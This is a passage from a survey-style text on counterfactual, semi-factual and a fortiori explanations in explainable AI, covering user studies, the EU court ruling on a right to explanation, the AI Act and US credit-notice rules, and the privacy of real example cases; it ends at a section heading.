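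### How do people correct a misclassified image?

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals rather than judge them. For *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, 42 computer science students edited 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. For example, a student told that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3 would change the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students had to make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot study, another five students edited 30 misclassified doodles.

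The researchers gave the same images to four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' search. People changed the digits much more than three of the algorithms did. Those who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less, but still more than the algorithms designed for minimal change. The fourth algorithm, which generates a new image from a compressed version of the original, changed the digits about as much as people did, or more.

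People's edits also made the digits clearer. The researchers repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the network's confidence in the correct digit. The average was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. People's edits to the doodles tended to add whole parts. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the algorithms made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

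Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical member of the other class rather than the nearest point across the decision boundary. The task may partly explain this. The students did not know where the network's boundary was, so drawing an unmistakable 5 was the sensible way to help the network. The researchers also averaged all the edits of an image before comparing them with the algorithms' versions. Averaging can smooth out individual quirks and make the digit look more typical, but it cannot explain why people's edits were so large, because it tends to bring the result closer to the original.

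The task also differs from a loan application because the image really was a 5, so making it look more like a 5 corrected an error. A refused applicant who could get the loan by asking for slightly less has no reason to become a typical successful borrower.

For images, though, the results are evidence against minimal change and partly support nearest unlike neighbours. A correctly labelled neighbour is a real 5, and people can usually recognize it as one. But it is in someone else's handwriting, and it may be an unusual 5 because it is the one most similar to the misclassified image. The students kept the original drawing and added what was missing. Methods that copy a meaningful part of a real unlike case into the query are closer to this than either a minimal edit or an unchanged neighbour. The experiment did not include neighbours, so we cannot tell from it how they would have compared.

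An earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues describe, did use real examples. The 1,150 participants drew objects for a classifier to recognize. When it failed to recognize an avocado, for instance, some people saw other drawings of avocados and others saw similar drawings of pears or potatoes. Only the avocado drawings improved people's understanding of the system. Delaney and colleagues call the pears and potatoes the counterfactual examples. But the person wanted the classifier to recognize an avocado, so the other avocados were the cases with the desired outcome.

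Realism seems to matter for tabular data too. In *User-centric explainable AI*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues say that people find a counterfactual coherent if it describes a realistic or typical situation. In experiments by Förster's group, people rated counterfactuals from the group's own method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

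### Learning from close or realistic counterfactuals

In one experiment, people learned less from realistic counterfactuals than from the closest ones. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes a game in which players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on the combination of leaves. After every two rounds, players saw choices that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only "plausible" ones, which came from the stored training cases and were in effect nearest unlike neighbours.

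The researchers expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but among the 74 people whose data they kept, the other group did better, with significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. The two groups rated the explanations about equally useful. Only the group with stored cases did significantly better than chance at identifying which plants mattered, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

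Realism had little chance to help in this game. The researchers had generated the data from all possible combinations of leaves and kept a random sample for training, so a combination missing from the training cases was just as possible as one among them. Restricting the counterfactuals to stored cases only moved them further from the player's choice. In lending or medicine, by contrast, many combinations are missing from the data because they do not occur.

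Another version of the game tested the direction of the comparison. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023), Kuhl describes four groups, which learned what would have been better, what would have been worse, both, or neither. Players who learned what would have been better outperformed those who learned what would have been worse, and understood the system better. This may be because the advice suited their aim, but it also gave them a choice they could copy in the next round.

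### Ranges, number lines and categories

The same counterfactual can also appear in different formats. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested six formats on 252 people who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan. The explanations gave either a single value or a range for each feature, in a table, in a sentence or on number lines. Any application within all the ranges was certain to succeed.

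Participants answered 12 questions, such as which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. Those given ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those given single values, and reported better understanding and more satisfaction. Many of those given single values assumed that an application close to the suggested values would probably succeed. This is unsafe because the bank's rule would approve a loan of 17 but not one of 18, though both are equally close to the suggested 17.5.

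In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, people who received ranges also estimated prices significantly more accurately than the control group. The loan experiment does not show how much people learned about the model, however, because participants could look at the explanation while they answered, and many answers followed directly from the ranges. An explanation that people can use while looking at it is still valuable to a loan applicant, who can keep it while deciding what to do.

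How well people understood tables, sentences and number lines did not differ significantly, but they answered the questions faster with number lines. They took 6 minutes on average, compared with just over 8 minutes with sentences.

People in the SafeLimit experiments learned more about categorical features than continuous ones, so another approach is to replace numbers with categories. Warren and colleagues first checked whether a system could select counterfactuals that changed a categorical feature. In five of the seven datasets they examined, almost no pairs that differed in three features or fewer included such a change. They therefore developed two ways to convert numbers into categories. The table shows both for a woman who weighs 90 kg and has been drinking for an hour.

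| Feature | Query case | Counterfactual | Global label | Local label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 90 kg | 100 kg | High | Higher |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | High | Higher |

The global method divides each feature at its median, which is 94 kg for weight, so the query's weight counts as low and the counterfactual's as high. But if the two weights were 100 kg and 115 kg, both would count as high and the difference would disappear. When Warren and colleagues required every difference to remain after the conversion, the method could explain only about 39% of queries, compared with about 80% when they required only one. The local method avoids this problem by comparing the counterfactual only with the query. It also favours changes in the direction that most of the other candidate counterfactuals share.

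Warren and colleagues tested both methods by computer, not on people. The psychological evidence fits the global method better, because people in the experiments did well with features that had only two possible values. Describing a weight as "higher" does not limit it to two values, because it could be higher by any amount. The global labels have a similar weakness, because the median may be far from the value at which the model's decision changes.

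Warren and colleagues suggest the labels mainly for people who want a general understanding of a system, such as those checking whether it is fair. They note that the original numbers can accompany the labels. The loan applicant would need those numbers, since he could not learn from "ask for a smaller loan" that 18 is still too much.

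## Does the law favour counterfactual explanations?

A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court partly supports the claim that counterfactual explanations comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It does not support the stronger claim that the law favours them over other explanations. US law requires lenders to give a different kind of explanation.

### The argument for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation could help someone affected by an automated decision to understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. In their view, an explanation can do all three without showing how the model works inside. For example, an applicant who learns that he would have got a loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 knows that his income counted against him. He can check whether the lender recorded it correctly,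 and he knows what income to aim for.

Counterfactuals also address some of companies' reasons for not explaining their decisions. A modern network can have more than ten million adjustable numbers, which nobody could usefully describe to a customer. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and other customers' privacy, and to stop people from gaming the system. A counterfactual discloses only how the decision depended on a few facts about the person. It does little to prevent gaming, however, because it shows people exactly which figure to change.

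Wachter and colleagues want companies to give counterfactuals after every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person helped make it. They propose this as good practice because they think the GDPR offers little support for any of the three aims. They claim that counterfactuals "meet and exceed" its requirements.

On Wachter and colleagues' reading, counterfactuals go beyond what the GDPR requires. But if the law does not require companies to explain individual decisions, explaining one with a similar past case also goes beyond it. It is less clear that counterfactuals meet all the GDPR's requirements, because some apply before a decision is made. A counterfactual can add to the information required at that stage but cannot replace it.

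### The dispute over a right to explanation

Four parts of the GDPR matter here. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself.

| Provision | What it gives a person |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, when a company collects or obtains the person's data |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information, on request, at any time |
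| Article 22 | Protection from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law |
| Recital 71 | The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, Article 22(3) also gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

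The word "explanation" appears only in the recital. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman discussed a "right to explanation" in the GDPR. A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. Selbst and Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 create one in effect, because information about a system's logic is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights.

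The argument against the right depends on timing. Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same words, so Wachter and colleagues infer that all three require the same information. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the company has decided anything, so this information must describe the system in general, which a standard privacy notice could do. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities supported this reading by describing Article 15(1)(h) as covering the expected consequences of the processing rather than a particular decision.

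A person can use Article 15 after a decision, when the company has specific reasons to disclose, which weakens the narrower reading. Wachter and colleagues recognized this possibility but still thought that reading was correct.

They also point out that the value of an explanation depends on what happens when someone contests a decision. If an employee decides the case from scratch, the reasons for the computer's decision may have no practical effect. If the company instead corrects the data and runs the model again, an explanation that reveals the error could change the result. The GDPR does not specify which should happen.

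### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

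When CK tried to have the decision enforced, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already provided enough. She took this to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company still owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data would have received the same value
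- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers

CK could in principle have used the first four items to calculate any counterfactual herself. The last item would have let her check whether the company had described its rule correctly.

#### Who has to explain?

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, but its case was on hold until the Court decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company, such as a lender or phone operator, draws strongly on it to decide whether to enter a contract. In that case, the agency cannot argue that it only calculated the score and leave the explanation to a client that, unlike the agency, does not know how the score works.

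Counterfactuals still face a difficulty, because the agency produces the score but its client may choose the threshold for refusal. The agency can tell a customer that a longer time at her address would raise her score by 20 points, but unless it knows the client's threshold, it can't tell her that this would have got her the contract.

#### What the Court decided

The Court examined the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in several languages. The Dutch version emphasizes that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant and the Spanish that it must be significant. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

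The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can contest it, so it held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". Paragraph 58 of the judgment defines this as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand.

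Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard by itself. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the system used them.

The ruling contradicts the narrow reading of Article 15 that Wachter and colleagues had preferred, but it supports the kind of explanation they recommended. In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

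### Is one counterfactual enough?

Paragraph 62 clearly permits something like a counterfactual but does not require one. The Court of Justice of the EU wrote that the national court "could, inter alia," accept this kind of information, which leaves room for other kinds. The Court of Justice was discussing profiling like CK's, not every automated decision, and its formal answer to the Vienna court does not mention variations in the data.

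On a generous reading, a counterfactual can be a complete explanation. Paragraph 62 comes just after the Court describes what an explanation must contain, and seems to apply that description to CK's case. If the Court had thought information about variations was only part of the answer, it could have said so.

On a stricter reading, paragraph 62 is only about form. The GDPR uses "transparent" and "intelligible" to describe how a company must communicate, and the press release describes information about variations as a way to meet those two requirements. The company would still have to explain the procedure and principles it applied. This reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because an explanation can be clear and still leave out most of the procedure.

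The loan applicant from the earlier sections has an income of 40, has been in his job for 2 years and asked for a loan of 20. If the bank tells him only that he would have got a loan of 17.5, he cannot tell which of his other data the model used, so this explanation alone would not meet the Court's standard.

The counterfactual might also fail to help the applicant contest the decision, which is the Court's main reason for requiring an explanation. Suppose his income is 46 but the bank has wrongly recorded it as 40. If the bank tells him that an income of 45 would have been enough, he will notice the error. If it mentions only the smaller loan, he may simply borrow less. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to guide people to errors in their data, but a counterfactual does this only if it changes the feature that is wrong. The applicant can separately request a copy of his data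 under a different part of Article 15, as the Court pointed out.

Discrimination raises the same problem. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. The authorities then made families repay support they had received. A counterfactual that changed a parent's nationality would have given the family strong grounds to object, but one that changed the parent's income would have hidden the discrimination.

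#### More counterfactuals, fewer secrets

The bank could give the applicant all three of his closest single changes: a loan of 17.5, an income of 45 or a third year in the job. Together they show that the model used all three features and how much each one mattered. This comes much closer to explaining the procedure. It also fits the Court's wording better, because referring to the extent to which variations matter suggests more than one example.

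But these three counterfactuals also reveal the bank's model. Borrowing £2,500 less, earning £5,000 more and staying another year each have the same effect. If the applicant guesses that the model adds up weighted features, he can infer the whole rule: a pound of borrowing counts twice as much as a pound of income, and a year counts as much as £5,000 of income. Copying a more complicated model takes far more counterfactuals, but Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in 2020 that outsiders can use them to build close copies of such models too.

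Wachter and colleagues say only that counterfactuals are less likely to reveal trade secrets, which is reasonable for a single counterfactual. This advantage weakens as a set of counterfactuals explains the model more fully.

#### Could a similar case be enough?

A nearest like neighbour (NLN) explains the procedure less well. If the bank tells the applicant that it also refused A, who earned slightly more, he learns neither which data the model used nor how it used them. The guidelines that the Court cites recommend "real, tangible examples" to illustrate the consequences of automated processing, not its logic.

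Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the principle behind precedent as treating similar cases alike, unless the new one differs significantly. A person who suspects unequal treatment needs to know what happened to people like her, which similar cases can show but a counterfactual does not.

People can also use real cases to check whether an explanation is true. Dun & Bradstreet had already given CK information that contradicted its own assessment, and she would have had to take a counterfactual from the same company on trust too. This is why the expert wanted the list of other scores. The Court did not make the right to an explanation depend on whether the person can check it this way, but it held that the company must explain how it reached the actual assessment, including why this differed from what it had told CK.

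The person has to understand whichever explanation a company chooses. The experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that counterfactuals guarantee this, since they improved people's predictions only slightly or not at all. The Court also tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision, not to the chance of a better result next time. The ruling therefore does not protect advice on what to change, which supporters often present as the main benefit of counterfactuals. Such advice is also limited because changing a feature in a model is different from acting in real life.

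### A neighbour is another person's record

In lending, a nearest like or unlike neighbour is another customer's financial record. To explain the refusal with A and B, the bank would have to tell the applicant what two other people earn, how much they asked to borrow and whether they got the loan.

Removing their names may not protect them. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The loan example has only three features, but real credit records often have many more. A neighbour is also chosen for being similar to the applicant, so he may have the same job or live in the same area, and the applicant may even know him.

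Goethals, Sörensen and Martens describe this risk in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). If a counterfactual is a real case, someone who recognizes the person from details such as age and location can learn the rest of the record. The paper proposes replacing the exact values with ranges that cover at least a chosen number of people. For B, the ranges might be an income of 38 to 42, a loan of 14 to 16 and one to three years in the job. But some combinations within the ranges may still lead to a refusal. Someone with an income of 38, a loan of 16 and one year in the job scores 11, and the bank would refuse the loan.

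#### What the Court said about other people's data

The Vienna court had asked what to do if CK could check the explanation only by seeing other people's data. In paragraphs 67 to 76, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company that believes an explanation contains other people's protected data, or a trade secret, must give this information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests involved and decides how much of the information the person may see.

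Neither the right of access nor the protection of trade secrets automatically prevails. The Court held that a country cannot have a general rule, like the one in Austrian law, that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. It also repeated that companies should, wherever possible, communicate personal data in ways that do not infringe other people's rights, and that protecting those rights should not lead them to withhold all information.

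This makes real neighbours impractical as a routine explanation for customers. A bank that refuses thousands of applications cannot ask an authority to review the neighbours for each one. If it can explain a refusal without using another customer's record, the principle of choosing the less intrusive method favours doing so.

A later ruling may make disclosure slightly easier. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court held that data with the identifying details removed can be personal data for one recipient but not another, depending on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person. This helps little when the recipient is a similar customer from the same town, who may recognise the person.

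#### How synthetic cases help

A synthetic counterfactual avoids most of the problem because it doesn't describe a real person. Wachter and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for expecting counterfactuals to fit the GDPR. The bank can tell the applicant, without consulting any other customer's record, that a loan of 17.5 would have been approved.

However, some generated counterfactuals are less private than others. Keane and Smyth's method and NICE both copy values from real cases. If NICE copies only B's loan of 15, the applicant learns almost nothing about B, but if it has to copy nearly every value, the counterfactual is B's record with small changes. The features that make a counterfactual plausible, such as closeness to real cases, can also make it more revealing.

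The bank can sometimes turn a native counterfactual into a statement about the applicant himself. B differs from him only in the size of the loan, so the bank can say, "With a loan of 15, you would have been approved," without mentioning B. This works because the model would approve the applicant with that change. However, he loses the evidence that the bank really did approve someone.

Factual explanations have no such simple substitute, because an invented refusal is not evidence of anything. The bank could instead give a summary, for example that it refused 46 of the 50 applications most like his. This keeps much of the evidence and reveals little about any individual if the group is large enough.

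Privacy is also less of a problem when the user is not a customer, because a loan officer or an auditor may already have permission to see past applications. The precedents in HYPO were published court cases, and data about mushrooms contains no personal information.

### EU law in December 2026

The right to an explanation that CK won depends on Article 22, which covers only decisions a computer makes by itself. If a loan officer makes the final decision without relying heavily on the score, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the ruling.

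The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations when a decision that relies on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk.

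According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organization that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual about the model covers neither completely. It shows what would have changed the model's output, but not how much the loan officer relied on that output or what else she considered. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals or similar cases.

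#### When does Article 86 start?

The start date for the right to an explanation under Article 86 is less clear than it should be. Under Article 113, which sets the AI Act's timetable, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception sets another date. None of the exceptions mentions Article 86, so on paper the right already applies, although Prajescu and Confalonieri gave the date as 2 August 2027.

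Article 86 may not yet be usable in practice. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

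The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore avoid the duty for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

#### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would have rewritten Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a contract decision even if a person could make it.

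The member states seem to have resisted this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi reported that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

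The Court based the right to an explanation on the right to request data, so the right to request data may matter as much as Article 22. The campaign group Liberties warns that the Commission's proposals would make it harder for people to obtain the data companies hold about them. Until a new law takes effect, the GDPR applies as the Court interpreted it in CK's case, and that interpretation binds other national courts dealing with similar questions.

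### Principal reasons in the United States

American law took a different approach long before counterfactual explanations became popular. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a notice of adverse action that states specific reasons or explains how to get them. These must be the principal reasons for the refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

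The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore list "length of employment" and "income" without any figures. Such a notice is closer to a short feature attribution than to a nearest unlike or nearest like case, because it tells the applicant which factors mattered but not what length of employment or income would have been enough.

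Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan group these notices with counterfactuals because both highlight a few features and omit the rest. A lender that chooses which features to mention has some power over what the applicant notices and does next.

The commentary's suggested way of choosing the reasons nevertheless resembles a search for unlike cases. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified, and list the factors on which he falls furthest below their average. Suppose the applicants who barely passed the bank's test had an average income of 41, an average loan of 21 and an average of 3.4 years in the job. The comparison, in points under the bank's rule, would be:

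| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Loan | −40 | −42 | None (2 points better) |
| Years in the job | 10 | 17 | 7 |

The notice would give length of employment as the first reason and income as the second. It would not mention the loan amount, although the bank would have approved a request for £2,500 less. But the reasons come from comparison with people the bank actually accepted, and the notice does not reveal any of their records.

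## Can one explanation use both kinds of case?

Several designs fall between the nearest like neighbour (NLN) and the nearest unlike neighbour (NUN), or combine a real case with hypothetical ones. Some use the NUN to find a more persuasive like case. Others describe a large change that would leave the outcome the same, or lead the user step by step from a past case to the query.

### Like cases that prove more

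An a fortiori argument reasons from a harder case to an easier one. If a strong swimmer could not cross a river, a weak swimmer certainly can't. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) applied this idea to case-based explanations. They argued that a like case between the query and the decision boundary is more convincing, so the nearest case is not always the best one to show.

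Suppose an app predicts that a man who drank 6 units is over the limit. The case base holds three men who match him in everything except how much they drank. With invented numbers, all four lie on a line that crosses the boundary:

| | NLN | Query | A fortiori case | Boundary | NUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of alcohol | 6.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Outcome | Over | Over (predicted) | Over | – | Under |
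| Distance from query, in units | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

The NLN is very similar to the drinker but is weak evidence that he is over the limit, because the man in that case drank more. The a fortiori case is three times as far from the drinker, but the man in it drank less and was still over the limit, so the drinker should be over it too. This reasoning works only if increasing the feature always pushes the outcome in the same direction. It would fail for the time since the last drink, because blood alcohol first rises and then falls.

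Doyle and colleagues chose such cases by their usefulness as explanations instead of their similarity. A case with a different outcome gets a utility of zero. For the rest:

utility(q, c) = w₁u₁(q₁, c₁) + w₂u₂(q₂, c₂) + …

Each u is a curve that an expert draws for one feature and one outcome, so five features and two outcomes require ten curves. When the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for alcohol gives high utility to people who drank less than the query and low utility to people who drank more. Utility also declines gradually for people who drank far less, since they are less comparable. Aryal and Keane (2023) report in *“Even if” Explanations* that the designers had to redefine their curves halfway through one user test.

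Cummins and Bridge replaced the curves with three rules that use the NUN as a guide:

- The simplest rule picks the like case closest to the NUN, which on the line above is the man who drank 4.5 units. If the "over" cases form two separate groups, however, it may pick one from the wrong side of the NUN.
- A stricter rule also requires the case to be closer to the query than the NUN is. With many features, a close match on a few can still hide a poor match on the others.
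- The most detailed rule counts the features on which the case is closer to the query than the NUN is. It picks the case with the highest count and settles ties by closeness to the NUN.

When a rule found no suitable case, the system showed the NLN instead. This happened for 20%, 41% and 24% of queries respectively in tests on the Dublin drinking data.

#### Do a fortiori cases convince people?

According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert in the original study preferred the case nearer the boundary to the NLN in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the NLN was identical to the query. Later results were mixed. Gates and colleagues report that people favoured cases chosen by utility for decisions about bronchiolitis, but not for drink-driving or an online clinic. Doyle and Cunningham (2006) found in a clinical evaluation, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*,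 that explanations made their bronchiolitis system more useful to practitioners. These explanations also included a written justification and an estimate of confidence, so the choice of case may not explain the improvement.

Cummins and Bridge asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. Their simplest rule beat the expert-style curves by 27 votes to 2. But the NLN was never an option, so the study compared ways of finding a fortiori cases and did not test whether such cases are better than the NLN.

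A convincing explanation can also be a problem, because cases near the boundary are the most likely to contain errors. Cummins and Bridge add that when a classifier's neighbours are almost evenly split, an explanation that hides the split can be misleading or even dangerous. Their method finds the NUN but does not show it. Leaving it out may keep the explanation persuasive, since adding a NUN lowered people's ratings in the experiment by Gates and colleagues. But users then don't see the case most likely to make them doubt a wrong prediction.

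### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual explanation describes a noticeable change to the query that would not change the outcome. It can restate the a fortiori case as a statement about the drinker: "Even if you had drunk only 4.5 units, you would still have been over the limit." Aryal and Keane trace semi-factuals in AI to the work on a fortiori cases.

A good counterfactual usually makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, while a good semi-factual makes a large change that does not. Both can locate the same boundary. The loan applicant from the earlier sections (income 40, loan 20, 2 years in the job) scores 10 under the bank's rule and needs 15. The explanations "with an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan" and "even with an income of £44,900, you would not have got it" give almost the same information about the rule.

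Counterfactuals and semi-factuals can affect people very differently. Aryal and Keane describe experiments by McCloy and Byrne that used stories such as one about Philip, who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice as a more important cause when told that another dessert would have spared him (a counterfactual), and as a less important one when told that a banana split would have caused the same reaction (a semi-factual). Semi-factuals can also discourage people from questioning an outcome, which is a serious drawback if the outcome is wrong.

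#### How a system finds a semi-factual

One simple method, which Aryal and Keane call the most distant neighbour, searches the cases with the query's outcome. It takes one feature at a time and separates the cases with higher values from those with lower ones. Within each group, it scores every case:

score = matching features / all features + gap on the chosen feature / largest such gap in the group

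The case with the highest score for any feature becomes the semi-factual. Suppose the bank also refused F, who earned 44, and G, who earned 20. Both wanted a loan of 20 and had been in their jobs for 2 years. Each matches the applicant on two of the three features and has the largest income gap in its group, so each scores 2/3 + 1 = 1.67. They tie because the score doesn't include which direction of change would help the applicant, even though "even if you earned 44" tells him something and "even if you earned 20" is obvious.

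Other methods start from a counterfactual. Some look for a like case between the counterfactual and the query, and others change the query towards the other class and stop just before the boundary. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) compared four methods guided by counterfactuals with four that were not, on seven datasets. Neither group was consistently better. The most distant neighbour method, using a revised score that favours cases differing on fewer features, had the best average rank, but no method did well on every measure.

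Cummins and Bridge's method was the least robust on six of the seven datasets, meaning that small changes to the query could greatly change the semi-factual it produced. This may be because the method relies on a single nearest unlike neighbour (NUN), and a small change to the query can change which case that is.

### Improving an outcome that is already good

A refused applicant may learn little from hearing that a higher income would not have helped, and may feel helpless. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023) therefore uses semi-factuals for people who got what they wanted but might do better. Applicant B has the same income and years in the job as the refused applicant, and got a loan of 15 with a score of 20. The bank could tell him that it would have approved him even if he had asked for 17.5.

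Kenny and Huang call the benefit to the person the "gain". It depends on what the person wants, so somebody has to define it for each user. Borrowing more is a gain for B only if he needs the money. For someone who wants to work fewer hours, the gain might be a lower income that still qualifies for the loan.

Their method, S-GEN, searches for several suggestions at once. It multiplies each suggestion's gain by its plausibility, and favours varied sets of suggestions and suggestions that would still work after small changes. With a loan of 17.5, B would score exactly 15 and would lose the approval if his income fell at all. With a loan of 17, his income could fall by £1,000 and he would still be approved. If a causal model is available, S-GEN also calculates how changing one feature would affect the others.

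To test the idea, Kenny and Huang showed 15 people three accepted and three refused loan applications. Each application came with a semi-factual and a counterfactual, which they rated for usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the counterfactuals for accepted loans described changes that would have led to a refusal, while S-GEN chose the semi-factuals for their benefit to the applicant. People may simply have preferred hearing how to get a better deal to hearing how to lose the loan. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness, not whether the explanations helped anyone. Aryal and Keane list this study and two earlier ones among the semi-factual user tests that have design flaws.

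### Explaining why the outcome holds

A semi-factual does not normally explain why such a large change makes no difference. Aryal and Keane (2026) add a reason in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. A plain semi-factual tells him that he could have borrowed $65,000. The fuller version adds that his credit score is good enough to allow this. The loan amount is the key feature, and they call the credit score the hidden feature.

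The method finds both features in four steps:

1. Choose a key feature. Search for plausible cases with the same outcome in which that feature changes as much as possible and the others as little as possible.
2. Create ten intermediate points between the query and each candidate, and use SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributes to the outcome at each point.
3. Pick the candidate for which the key feature's contribution declines most consistently.
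4. Name the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the hidden feature.

The method repeats this for every feature and keeps the best result. As Mark asks for more money, the loan amount counts less in his favour, and the model relies more on his credit score. Aryal and Keane found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals produced by earlier methods.

However, the hidden feature may not be the main reason. The method measures how steadily a contribution rises, not by how much, so a tiny but steady increase can outrank a large, uneven one. B's income helps keep him above the threshold, but its contribution is the same whatever loan he requests, because the bank's rule simply adds up the features.

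In the first user test, 15 people saw 32 loan applications, each with a plain and a fuller semi-factual, and chose the more useful one. They chose the fuller one 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. This is fairly weak evidence for the method, since the fuller version contained everything in the plain one plus a reason. A fairer comparison would have given the plain version a reason too, but one the method had not selected.

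Another 15 people compared two plain semi-factuals, one the method rated good and one it rated bad. They preferred the good one 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense the hidden feature even when the explanation does not mention it. But the good semi-factuals also made larger changes to the key feature, and people may just have found those more informative. Neither test measured whether people understood the model better.

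### From a real example to the query

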